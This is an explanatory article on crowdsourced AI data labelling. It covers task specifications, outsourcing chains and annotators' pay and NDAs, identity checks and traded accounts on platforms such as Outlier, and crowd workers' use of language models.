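# Crowdsourced Data Labelling: Hidden Annotators, Task Design and Label Reliability

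## How training data get labelled, and by whom

Data annotation means adding information to raw data by hand so that developers can use it to train or test an AI system. An annotator might draw a box around a cyclist in a photograph, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write a caption for a video. The information an annotator adds to an item is called a label. The requester is the company or researcher that commissions the labels and writes the instructions. Requesters and annotators often never meet, because much of the work passes through online marketplaces and contractors.

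*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into three kinds. Labelling means identifying or categorising something already in the data, such as the people in an image or the species of a plant. Evaluation means judging an item, either against a written scoring guide, as when marking an essay, or by personal preference, as when choosing between two chatbot replies. Production means making new data, such as a video caption. The kinds differ in how far anyone can check the result. Annotators who draw a box around the same pedestrian should produce nearly the same box, but they could caption the same video differently. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement between annotators may mean little for preferences and produced text.

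### Why a model depends on its labels

In supervised learning, the method behind most image recognition, a developer shows a model an item, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next output is closer to the label. Training searches for the model f that minimises the sum of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all items, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and L is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Nothing in that sum checks whether the label matches what the image actually shows. If annotators make scattered mistakes, a model can partly average them out over many examples, but training cannot distinguish a mistake that most annotators share from a real pattern.

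Some odd labelling rules are deliberate. Annotators for the driving dataset nuScenes must include any rider in the box for a bicycle, as *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) points out. A model trained on those labels will box the rider and bicycle together and label the pair a bicycle. The requester wanted this for road safety, though it would surprise anyone who read only the class name.

Developers also need labels to test a model. They hold back part of the data from training and count how often the model's output matches the labels in this test set. A wrong label therefore penalises a model that answers correctly and rewards one that repeats the error. Such faults also occur in data other than photographs. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing models, and a check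 of 138 of the problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

### One photograph, from specification to training set

For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) recorded 53 hours of video with a camera behind a car's windscreen in 31 cities in 12 European countries. They kept every 80th frame, or one picture every four seconds. A picture might show a pedestrian standing behind a parked van, with about half the body in view.

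Before annotators start, the requester has to decide what a correct box is. Braun and colleagues wanted a tight box around the whole person, with the annotator estimating any hidden part, because later steps such as tracking a person from frame to frame work better with the full body. The labelling guide of CAM2, a Purdue University project that copied most of its rules from an older image benchmark, specifies a box around only the visible part. Neither rule is wrong, but a model trained under one and tested under the other would score lower because it had learned a different rule.

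*MOT16* (2016), a benchmark for tracking people through video, tells annotators to estimate the extent of a partly hidden body from the person's expected size, shadows and reflections, and earlier and later frames. In *CityPersons* (2017), the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software builds a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. A line 170 pixels long gives a box about 70 pixels wide. Dividing the area of the visible part's box by the area of the full box gives the share of the person in view, about one half in this example. Datasets also classify the same degree of occlusion differently. According to the categories in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), a pedestrian who is 50% hidden counts as "moderate" occlusion in EuroCity Persons and as "heavy" in CityPersons.

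The requester then puts the rules into instructions. In *Writing Instructions*, Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of labels, advises customers to look through a sample of their data first. It says the instructions should cover the smallest object worth labelling, hidden and cut-off objects, and which choice to favour in doubtful cases, with at least one picture for each point. Customers should keep revising until the rules cover at least 90% of the cases they see, which can still leave up to 10% to the annotator's judgement.

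Actual specifications can be rougher than that. *Mixed Signals* (2025) reproduces the form its research team gave the annotation company Segments.ai for labelling scans from lidar, a laser sensor that records a scene as points in space. Default answers apply wherever the customer gives none. Several entries read "TBD", and the table for edge cases is empty. Annotators should leave unclear objects unlabelled under the general rules but put them in an "unsure" category under the rules for drawing boxes, so they could treat a shape that might be a pedestrian either way.

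The photograph is then sent to annotators, usually through software. In Scale AI's technical documentation for lidar work, a request includes the instructions and a web address for returning the finished label. Any approved worker can take the task on a marketplace, while an annotation company adds it to a team's queue. The annotator opens the image in a drawing tool, decides whether the figure behind the van is a pedestrian, guesses where the feet are, and draws the label.

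Someone may then check the box. Braun and colleagues asked for boxes accurate to two pixels and had a separate team review them. For *CrowdHuman* (2018), a dataset of crowded scenes, at least one other annotator checked every label. The requester receives a short record with a class name, the coordinates of the box and sometimes a grade for visibility. For a three-dimensional box, Sama, an outsourcing firm, delivers the coordinates of eight corners and a field for visibility. These records don't show how unsure the annotator was about the feet. The requester then puts each image and its record into one of three sets. EuroCity Persons used 60% of its data for training, 10% for tuning during development and 30% for the final test.

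### Platforms, annotation companies and in-house staff

Who labels the data depends on how the requester hires. A crowd-work platform is a marketplace that offers small tasks to a large pool of self-employed people. According to Silva's report for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, the platform pays by the task, and only if the requester approves the work. An annotator's only training may be reading the instructions, which may also be their only contact with the requester.

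Annotation companies work more like ordinary employers. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes full-time staff with fixed salaries, office computers and benefits. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of two annotation centres in one such company, found that senior annotators checked the work of entry-level ones and that team leads had often started as annotators. Some projects had hundreds of annotators producing more than 50,000 annotations a day. The company's headquarters won the contracts and passed the work to the centres, so the centres had at best indirect contact with the requester.

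Salaried labelling jobs can be insecure and poorly paid. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman who earned about $230 a month before tax at Sama, working nights in Meta's software. In April 2026 Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work in Nairobi. Sama said publicly that it was complying with Kenyan employment law and supporting the people affected.

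In-house annotation, where the requester's own staff produce the labels, is the least publicly documented arrangement. It is common in small research teams. All ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had annotated data themselves, and nine had also managed annotation projects. An annotator in such a team can take the question about the pedestrian's feet to the person who wrote the rule. Silva reports that large developers rarely disclose whether they label data in-house or outsource the work.

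These types overlap. *Whose AI Dream?* lists the Australian company Appen among the platforms, while Silva lists it among the outsourcing firms. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) cites evidence that general-purpose marketplaces have been giving way to specialised platforms that sell a full service. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a provider's name whether its annotators have a salary, a supervisor or someone who can answer their questions.

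### From Mechanical Turk to expert work

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to help label data in its own store and opened it in 2005 as the first large crowd-work platform. Workers earned a few cents for jobs such as tagging images or transcribing audio, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Researchers used the platform to build ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs sorted into categories, and image models trained on ImageNet proved a good starting point for other tasks. Datasets kept growing, and by 2018 one called Open Images held 15.4 million boxes drawn around objects. To train chatbots, companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI later hired thousands of people to write example replies and rate the chatbots' answers. More recently, developers have paid lawyers, doctors and other professionals to define good work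 in their fields. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026.

### The market in 2026

Almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, according to a count Silva takes from the business database Crunchbase. Silva also searched public sources and found 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though many recruit their workers elsewhere. The figure of 30 is a minimum because the firms disclose little.

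Nobody seems to know how much money is involved. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) cites a market research company that put the sector at $3.8 billion in 2024, while Arends quotes another that put it at $1.2 billion for the same year. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with what single companies now earn. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals to train models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models. Those figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors who do the work.

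Pay varies widely. One Venezuelan annotator who works for five platforms from her home in Medellín told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, Dawn reports. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in biology or Malay, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found rates of $150 an hour or more for some experts. Headcounts also depend on who is counted. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but the company says about 30,000 work on its platform in a given week.

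### What models annotate, and what people still do

Models now do much of the labelling. For its driving system, *Poutine* (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, to describe the scenes in two driving datasets and explain why the car moved as it did. No person labelled anything or checked the output. A more cautious approach starts with human labels. In *SCOUT* (2025), human annotators labelled a small number of driving scenes, the developers tuned a large model on those labels, and that model labelled new scenes to train a smaller, cheaper one. Any misreading by the annotators can spread to the large model's labels and then to the smaller model. In other projects, people review text that a model has drafted.

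Ma and colleagues tested how well models can replace annotators outright. They gave models roughly what nuScenes gives its human annotators, written class definitions and a few example pictures, and asked for three-dimensional boxes in lidar scans. Their best system scored 25.4 on mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, which is far too low to hand the job over to models. The paper gives the baseline score as 12.1 in its abstract and 6.3 in its introduction. The task is unusually demanding because the guidelines contain no three-dimensional examples, and models newer than those of mid-2025 may well do better.

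People also correct the mistakes of systems already in use. In *Making Data Work Count*, annotators identified shoppers a till-less shop's software had failed to recognise, and corrected its billing errors. Evaluation and production, though, seem to be growing fastest. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of people who train AI to do their own former jobs, describes a writer called Katya who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

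A computer can test code by running it, but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write these lists as the test. Demand has moved in the same direction in China, where 虎嗅网 describes data companies selling practice tasks, simulated software for models to work in, and programs that check the answers. A record of one person's complete workflow on a real job can sell for around 10,000 yuan there.

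## How outsourcing separates AI developers from annotators

An AI developer that outsources annotation contracts with a vendor, a company that sells labels. The vendor may give the work to its own staff, hire a subcontractor or post the work on a crowd-work platform, so the person who labels the data may be two or three companies away from the developer. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.IO have mapped part of this trade. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, their map traces work from 39 African countries through subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. At each step, someone decides how much the next company or the annotator needs to know.

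### From developer to vendor

The vendor knows who its client is, what the labels should look like, when they are due and what the client will pay. It also knows how much it depends on that client. Silva found that a single technology company sometimes accounts for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen responded by cutting $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. Silva could not establish how many of Appen's self-employed annotators lost work.

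Developers set conditions for vendors. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, AFP reporter Rojas (2025) writes that Anthropic requires pay of at least $16 an hour and rules on wellbeing for people who handle sensitive material. OpenAI told AFP it has strict rules on safety and fair pay, and Google said it imposes a code of conduct and carries out regular audits. Amazon referred Silva to standards that apply to all its suppliers. Silva objects that outsiders can't tell whether such commitments work, because the companies disclose so little about their vendors and how they oversee them.

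Fairwork, a research project that scores employers and platforms on working conditions, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Appen says it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage everywhere. Scale AI calls the Fairwork evaluation "overly subjective in key areas".

Amazon screens the annotation companies it recommends on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and technology controls, and checks whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks labour conditions.

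The extra layer can also change what a developer publishes about its annotators, because a developer that no longer recruits them has to get information about them from someone else. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, quotes two statements from Anthropic. In 2022, the company's researchers recruited annotators themselves, mainly on Mechanical Turk, and reported that 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic wrote that it works with several platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers", and listed the kinds of task.

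### From vendor to annotator

Workers on annotation platforms often aren't told who the client is. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, drew on a year spent mapping these platforms, where job posts commonly identified a project only by a nickname or a short description. One project on the Telus platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Another asked people in six countries for pictures of their passports, driving licences and gun licences. Neither post named a client. Dias also cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation, which revealed in February 2026 that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit called Big Safari, whose suppliers included Appen.

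Annotators who don't know how their labels will be used can't object to that use. They also can't rely on it to decide unclear cases, such as whether the box drawn around a pedestrian should include the half that is hidden.

Posada interviewed 38 annotators in Latin America, most of them in Venezuela, for *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026). Most of the annotators did not know who they were working for or what their work was for, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). They saw only the tasks, and Posada describes the algorithm as their manager.

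Salaried staff may know little more. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former content moderators, who had reviewed posts for social networks, to request their files from Sama and from Teleperformance, another outsourcing firm. One Teleperformance contract gave the job title as "Customer service representative grade 1A" without defining the grade, though the worker also moderated content. Another worker was told at hiring that the job would only involve translation, but then had to moderate content too. Only one of the two Sama workers received a description of the work, which used the language of customer service and mentioned neither traumatic material nor content moderation by name. Five people at two companies can't represent an industry, and the researchers don't claim they do, but the contracts and the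 job description are the companies' own documents.

Companies at the top of an outsourcing chain can control the workers at the bottom even when information doesn't reach them. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes how the IT company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020. It did so partly because of bad publicity about conditions at its Arizona centre, and partly because Meta controlled the work so tightly, through its own software and automated management, that Cognizant could not move into more valuable parts of the business. Most of Cognizant's workforce in Hyderabad went to another large subcontractor. Ahmad argues that a new employer in such cases typically keeps the same surveillance and low pay.

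### From annotator back to developer

Developers receive labels from annotators but very little other information. Posada describes a Venezuelan family who came home from Colombia during the pandemic with no income. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and began labelling cars, signs and roads on an old school computer. He first earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was working on Hive and on Scale AI's platform Remotasks. They learned from YouTube tutorials, and the children specialised in road images. In December 2020 the family made $20 in a day, their highest daily earnings, by labelling objects in apartments. Pay then fell so far that by summer 2021 their work on Hive no longer earned the $5 a week they needed to withdraw any money.

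A developer could not tell from the record it received that a child had made the label, how the child had learned the rules or what the work had paid. Researchers also came across Venezuela's role indirectly. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada recalled that around 2019 a colleague had noticed heavy traffic from Venezuela to annotation sites and could not explain it.

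Platforms that pay self-employed annotators for each accepted label also lack the usual reason to record hours, including time spent waiting for work, reading instructions or redoing rejected items. Scale AI told Silva that Remotasks annotators are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. But Rojas reports that Remotasks pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Outsiders can't resolve this conflict without records of both time worked and money paid.

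### Confidentiality agreements

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) keep annotators from filling these gaps themselves. The two that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama covered information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. By the researchers' reading, workers could breach them by discussing their own hours or performance targets. The agreements bound workers for five years after they left, and Sama could seek a court order as well as damages. Neither worker had received a copy when hired.

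Agreements like these can also hide who owes a worker money. Oskarina Fuentes, the annotator in Medellín who works for five platforms, told Rojas that one of her employers had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work. She could not name the company because she had signed an NDA.

Many workers also declined to speak to researchers preparing *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report on annotators and content moderators by the human rights organisation Equidem. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 68 of the 110 workers they approached in Kenya (62%) and 75 of the 105 in Colombia (71%) declined. When the researchers asked why, organisers and union leaders said that NDAs had created a culture of fear.

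That explanation is plausible, given terms like Sama's, but it comes from people who campaign for these workers, not from the workers who refused. Some may have feared losing their jobs whatever they had signed, or not wanted to talk to strangers about disturbing material. To separate these reasons, researchers would need refusal rates among similar workers who had never signed an NDA. The refusals also limit what Equidem's 113 interviews can show about other workers, since those who refused may have been treated better or worse than those who talked.

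The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* includes the companies' replies to Equidem. Meta said it requires contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them. Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline and other improvements. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, did not respond.

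### Deciding whether to warn annotators

Requesters also choose how much to tell annotators about upsetting material. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowd-work tasks involving sensitive content such as hate speech, harassment or graphic violence. Sixteen were from industry and seven from universities, and all but one were in the United States. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer described one such task, including what workers were told beforehand and what happened after the task went online.

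Task designers varied widely in how they warned workers about distressing content. One said that a task involved hate speech or stereotypes and explained why it might be distressing. Another warned only that there "might be sensitive or controversial material". Some relied on keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to infer the rest. Several asked for consent first. One told workers they could leave at any time without harm to their standing, though anyone who left early lost the payment.

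Designers who held back mostly worried about their data. They feared priming, where a description of the content changes how people respond to it. One designer who wanted workers to annotate bias in job advertisements thought that too much detail beforehand could distort the results. They also feared biased samples, because a warning may put off the people whom the material affects most. For a similar reason, one designer did not use a filter on the platform Prolific that would have limited a task to workers who had agreed to sensitive content. Others expected warnings and screening to shrink the pool of workers and slow the project down. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen such material online.

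The concern about priming is reasonable when a requester wants a spontaneous reaction. It is much weaker when annotators apply a fixed rule, such as marking every post that contains a threat, because the instructions have to describe the content anyway.

Designers had little obligation to warn workers. One in industry said that failing to inform them would have "no consequences", and ethics boards had exempted all the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Some designers gave warnings anyway, out of conviction or because they thought a good reputation would attract careful workers. One recalled that more answers were short and vague after he or she failed to warn people properly, but there was no comparison group, and workers may have had other reasons for writing less.

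The study relies on what designers remembered and chose to share. Most of them worked in universities, research groups or small organisations, so large commercial operations may do things differently. Scale AI told AFP that its workers always get a warning about sensitive topics and can stop a task at any time. Plaintiffs in several US lawsuits accuse the company of, among other things, exposing them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards.

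### Why so little is public

Some critics think AI companies hide this workforce on purpose. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argued this to Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”*. Other explanations are less damning, and they account for different parts of what researchers have found.

Some solid evidence supports developers' concern about trade secrecy. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly said it would cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta away from Google's strategy, priorities and data. Scale AI had reportedly been earning $150 million a year from Google, about a fifth of its income. A rival can evidently learn a lot about what a developer is building from a list of its annotation tasks, which is a good reason to hide clients' names and keep instructions confidential. But it is hard to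 see how stopping workers from talking about their own shifts protects a developer's secrets.

Those restrictions fit better with an effort to keep legal distance from workers. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Gemini, fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and conditions. A Google spokesman told AFP that "as the employer, GlobalLogic is responsible" for employment conditions. Meta has also denied responsibility for Kenyan workers hired through an intermediary. Silva responds that developers shape those conditions through their prices and deadlines, and by moving contracts between vendors. The chain of contractors clearly gives developers this defence, but showing that they built it for that purpose would take internal documents or testimony from the people who made the decision.

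Low cost explains the outsourcing better than it explains the secrecy. The identity-document project Dias found paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India for the same pictures. Fairwork's survey, which Silva cites, found that crowd workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well. Posada argues in *Platform Extractivism* that platforms took advantage of Venezuela's economic collapse to find people who would accept such terms. Hiding the client might also help keep pay down, since annotators can hardly bargain with a client they can't identify. The Appen case may support this. Google ended the contract a year after US workers on the project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, but it said its aim was efficiency.

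Protecting annotators' privacy would justify withholding their names, but not averages. Anthropic's 2022 figures on age and education, for example, identified nobody. The five moderators who worked with Tighanimine and colleagues declined anonymity, having already spoken publicly about their jobs.

Some information probably gets lost unintentionally, because labelling software returns only what it was built to return, such as bounding boxes. A designer told Qian and colleagues that one platform put its feedback form at the end of the task, so people who quit early, perhaps because the content upset them, never saw it. But companies also withhold some information deliberately. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to Silva, though they could have answered from their own accounts.

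### How hidden conditions could affect labels

The most obvious way poor conditions damage labels is by making workers rush. Dias found that Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta, through Appen, had to check 40 an hour. They had 90 seconds for each item and earned about 10 US cents for it. Many items concerned complicated subjects, such as politics or the floods that had devastated parts of Brazil. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, workers often asked ChatGPT. Meta and Appen declined to answer questions about the work.

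A requester in that position may pay for human judgement and unknowingly receive answers that come partly from a chatbot. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

Workers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *This is Capitalism*, a current or former colleague's account from Spain of outsourced work for Apple, Luciana complains of impossible productivity targets.

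Moderators in Kenya could lose pay for missing their targets even when the content was complex and unclear, according to testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*.

Annotators may also have no official place to ask questions. Appen tells its workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats, but they do so anyway. Dias reached them through the groups where they trade support and instructions for completing tasks. The Venezuelan family used YouTube for help. Such help may well improve labels, but a popular tutorial that gets one rule wrong could teach the same error to hundreds of people, and the requester would never know the source.

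When a platform pays only for approved labels, fear of rejection could lead unsure annotators to guess what the checker will accept, and the label won't show that they guessed.

Researchers have documented the pace, the pay, the contract terms and the refusals to speak, but they have mostly inferred the damage to labels. Dias reports that the quality of fact-checking suffered but gives no error rate, and neither Posada's account of the family nor the interviews by Qian and colleagues includes a check of labels against a reference. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving two groups of annotators the same items, for which reference labels are known, and telling only one group what the labels are for and whom to ask when in doubt. Experiments on pay have used a similar design, but they vary only the pay.

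## Why platforms cannot always say who did the work

Requesters usually have to rely on the platform to find out who labelled their data. The platform knows more than they do because it pays the workers and tries to keep out fraud, but it mostly knows about accounts. Establishing that the person who opened an account also did the work is harder.

### What an identity check establishes

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who write and rate chatbot answers, has a largely automated sign-up process. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, applicants give their name and address, confirm their phone number, and supply identity and tax details. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and Remotasks, also allows the company to collect selfies, video and pictures of a government document, and to take facial measurements from them, at sign-up and "at regular intervals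 thereafter". The company also logs the network address and identifiers of the worker's device.

Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, was less demanding. It said the company could ask for proof of identity "in certain instances" and did not mention face measurements or repeated checks. Scale AI may well have tightened its checks since then, although a privacy policy only sets out what a company may collect, not how often it does.

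Each check establishes something narrow. A confirmed phone number shows that someone can receive messages on it. A network address shows where a connection appears to come from, and workers can disguise this. Scale AI uses a company called Persona for the face check. In its policy for LinkedIn users, Persona says it uses the document and selfie to verify that the document is authentic and that the user is the person pictured in it. A successful check links a face to a document at one moment, but someone else could be doing the tasks an hour later. Repeating the check shortens the periods in which that could happen unnoticed, but it still doesn't show a requester whether the worker speaks good Italian or can recognise a tumour on a scan.

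### How requesters choose workers they can't see

On many marketplaces, requesters never see these documents and choose workers by filters and past record. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters in the United States between November 2022 and January 2023, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. Many thought of the workers as "the general public", and one had "no idea" who was completing the tasks.

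Several requesters filtered by country. One wanted people familiar with American news, so accepted only US residents. Another needed several dialects of English and selected workers from the matching countries, knowing that some might only appear to live there. A third posted tasks during working hours in the target countries, then guessed from longer answers whether a worker's "ethnic background" fitted. A country filter can at best show where someone lives now, and a person who moved to Ireland last year may know little about Irish English.

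To find native speakers, some requesters trusted the platform's language label, while others assumed that anyone in a mainly English-speaking country would qualify. Rothschild and colleagues point out that a fluent immigrant might do the task perfectly well. Fluency is probably enough for sorting customer complaints by topic. A requester studying a dialect needs people who grew up with it, but a platform can't determine that from a worker's passport.

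The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. One interviewee considered anything above 95% good, another required 98%, and a third 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. These figures measure whether earlier requesters were satisfied, often with very different work, and they depend on how each requester decides what to reject. One interviewee rejected work only when someone deliberately tried to "poison the data", so careless workers could keep a high approval rate. With other requesters, a careful worker could lose approval over a misunderstanding, or because the requester rejected good work to avoid paying.

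Amazon also sold access to "Masters", workers with a badge for good performance, though it explained only vaguely how they earned it. One requester calculated that Masters cost less overall, despite their higher price, because their results were so much better. Another stopped using them after reading on a forum that ordinary filters could find equally good workers.

A qualification test measures ability more directly if it resembles the real task. But workers repeatedly had to prove skills they had already shown elsewhere, and many requesters didn't pay them for the time this took. Some requesters also judged finished work by how quickly it was done or by keyboard activity. Speed is a poor guide to honesty in skilled work, since someone who draws boxes all day will be much faster than a requester who has drawn a few for practice.

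The study can't show how common these habits are, because students on a graduate course conducted most of the interviews and found many participants through their own contacts, and only 14 of the 52 requesters were working on commercial products. Similar filters are still in use. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with a model's help, limited its recruitment on Prolific to workers who were in the United States or Britain, spoke English as a first language, had attended college and had approval rates of at least 95%.

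### Bought, rented and shared accounts

Platforms tie a worker's approval rate, country and passed tests to an account. If the account changes hands, the next user gets all of them.

Platforms often pay more for the same work in richer countries, which gives people a reason to trade accounts. AlgorithmWatch reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers followed Facebook advertisements for accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Some sellers offered verified accounts outright. In other cases, an account holder in Europe or North America lets someone elsewhere do the work, and the two split the pay.

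The reporters first posed as a Spaniard called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's details so that he could open an Outlier account in Spain. The reporters let him begin but stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. They then tried to buy an account from another member of the group. They paid the agreed $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account.

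They next advertised, under a Romanian alias, Tudor, for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya responded. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. Another sent pictures, with dates and project names, of what he said was his work on an Italian account. A third, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

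The investigation shows that people openly offer and seek such accounts, and the pictures make it likely that some get work through them. It doesn't show how many of Outlier's workers do so. A group's membership doesn't measure how many accounts are traded, and some sellers evidently take the money without handing over an account. The reporters never obtained a working account or watched anyone complete a task on one. If the man was telling the truth, the blocked accounts suggest that Outlier's checks catch many of these accounts.

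AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that the company watches for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

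Some people share accounts without any link to organised fraud. Relatives may take turns on one account, and a specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that some people lend accounts to undocumented migrants free of charge.

A borrowed account doesn't necessarily produce worse labels. A mathematician in Nairobi can check a proof as well as one in Milan. Labels become less reliable when the task depends on something the account's details wrongly suggest the worker has, such as knowledge of Italian slang. They may also become less reliable when one person works through several accounts, because a requester who sends the same item to three accounts as a check could receive one person's opinion three times and mistake it for agreement.

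### Annotators who let a language model answer

The right person may be at the keyboard but have a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran an older summarising task on Mechanical Turk. They used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The task suited chatbots unusually well, and they warned that the figure might not apply to other work.

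Later that year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested how requesters could reduce that use. About 30% of workers on another summarising task used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by roughly half. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, so a requester who checked only their quality would have had little reason to object.

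Newer figures measure different things and don't form a trend with the old ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Some users may not have admitted it. Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written answers. This figure doesn't show what share of the answers were machine-written. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often (60%), so others may have missed them. On the other hand, people worried about the problem were probably more likely to take the survey.

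All these figures concern written text. People may be less likely to use a chatbot for drawing a box or choosing from a list, since a click can be quicker. But the Brazilian fact-checkers who used ChatGPT were giving verdicts rather than writing essays, and models can now operate a web page without help.

Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions: 21 warned workers not to use models, 19 added questions to check that workers were paying attention, 10 disabled copy and paste, and 6 added puzzles meant to stop bots. Velutharambath and colleagues think warnings are necessary but not enough, and note that a warning might give workers the idea of using a model. Prolific now offers its own authenticity checks for free-text answers. Some researchers have switched to small in-house groups whose work they can check regularly.

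Detecting model use afterwards is no easier. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers. Both can mislead, because some people write stiffly and experienced workers are fast. Automatic detectors become much less accurate when someone rewords the text. Even so, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected submissions they suspected and 17 blocked the workers, so honest workers may have lost pay and had their approval rates lowered. Six researchers kept the suspect text and treated it like the rest of their data.

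Whether an annotator's use of a model matters depends on what the requester needs. A requester who needs the opening hours of 500 shops may not care how an annotator found them, as long as the hours are correct. But a chatbot can't replace human annotators if the requester wants to know how people in Ghana react to a joke.

### The complaints over Outlier

Platforms monitor workers more closely to learn more about who is working and how. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI's monitoring under the EU's data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each was on behalf of an individual worker on its Outlier platform. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000, though nobody has established how many of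 them the monitoring affects.

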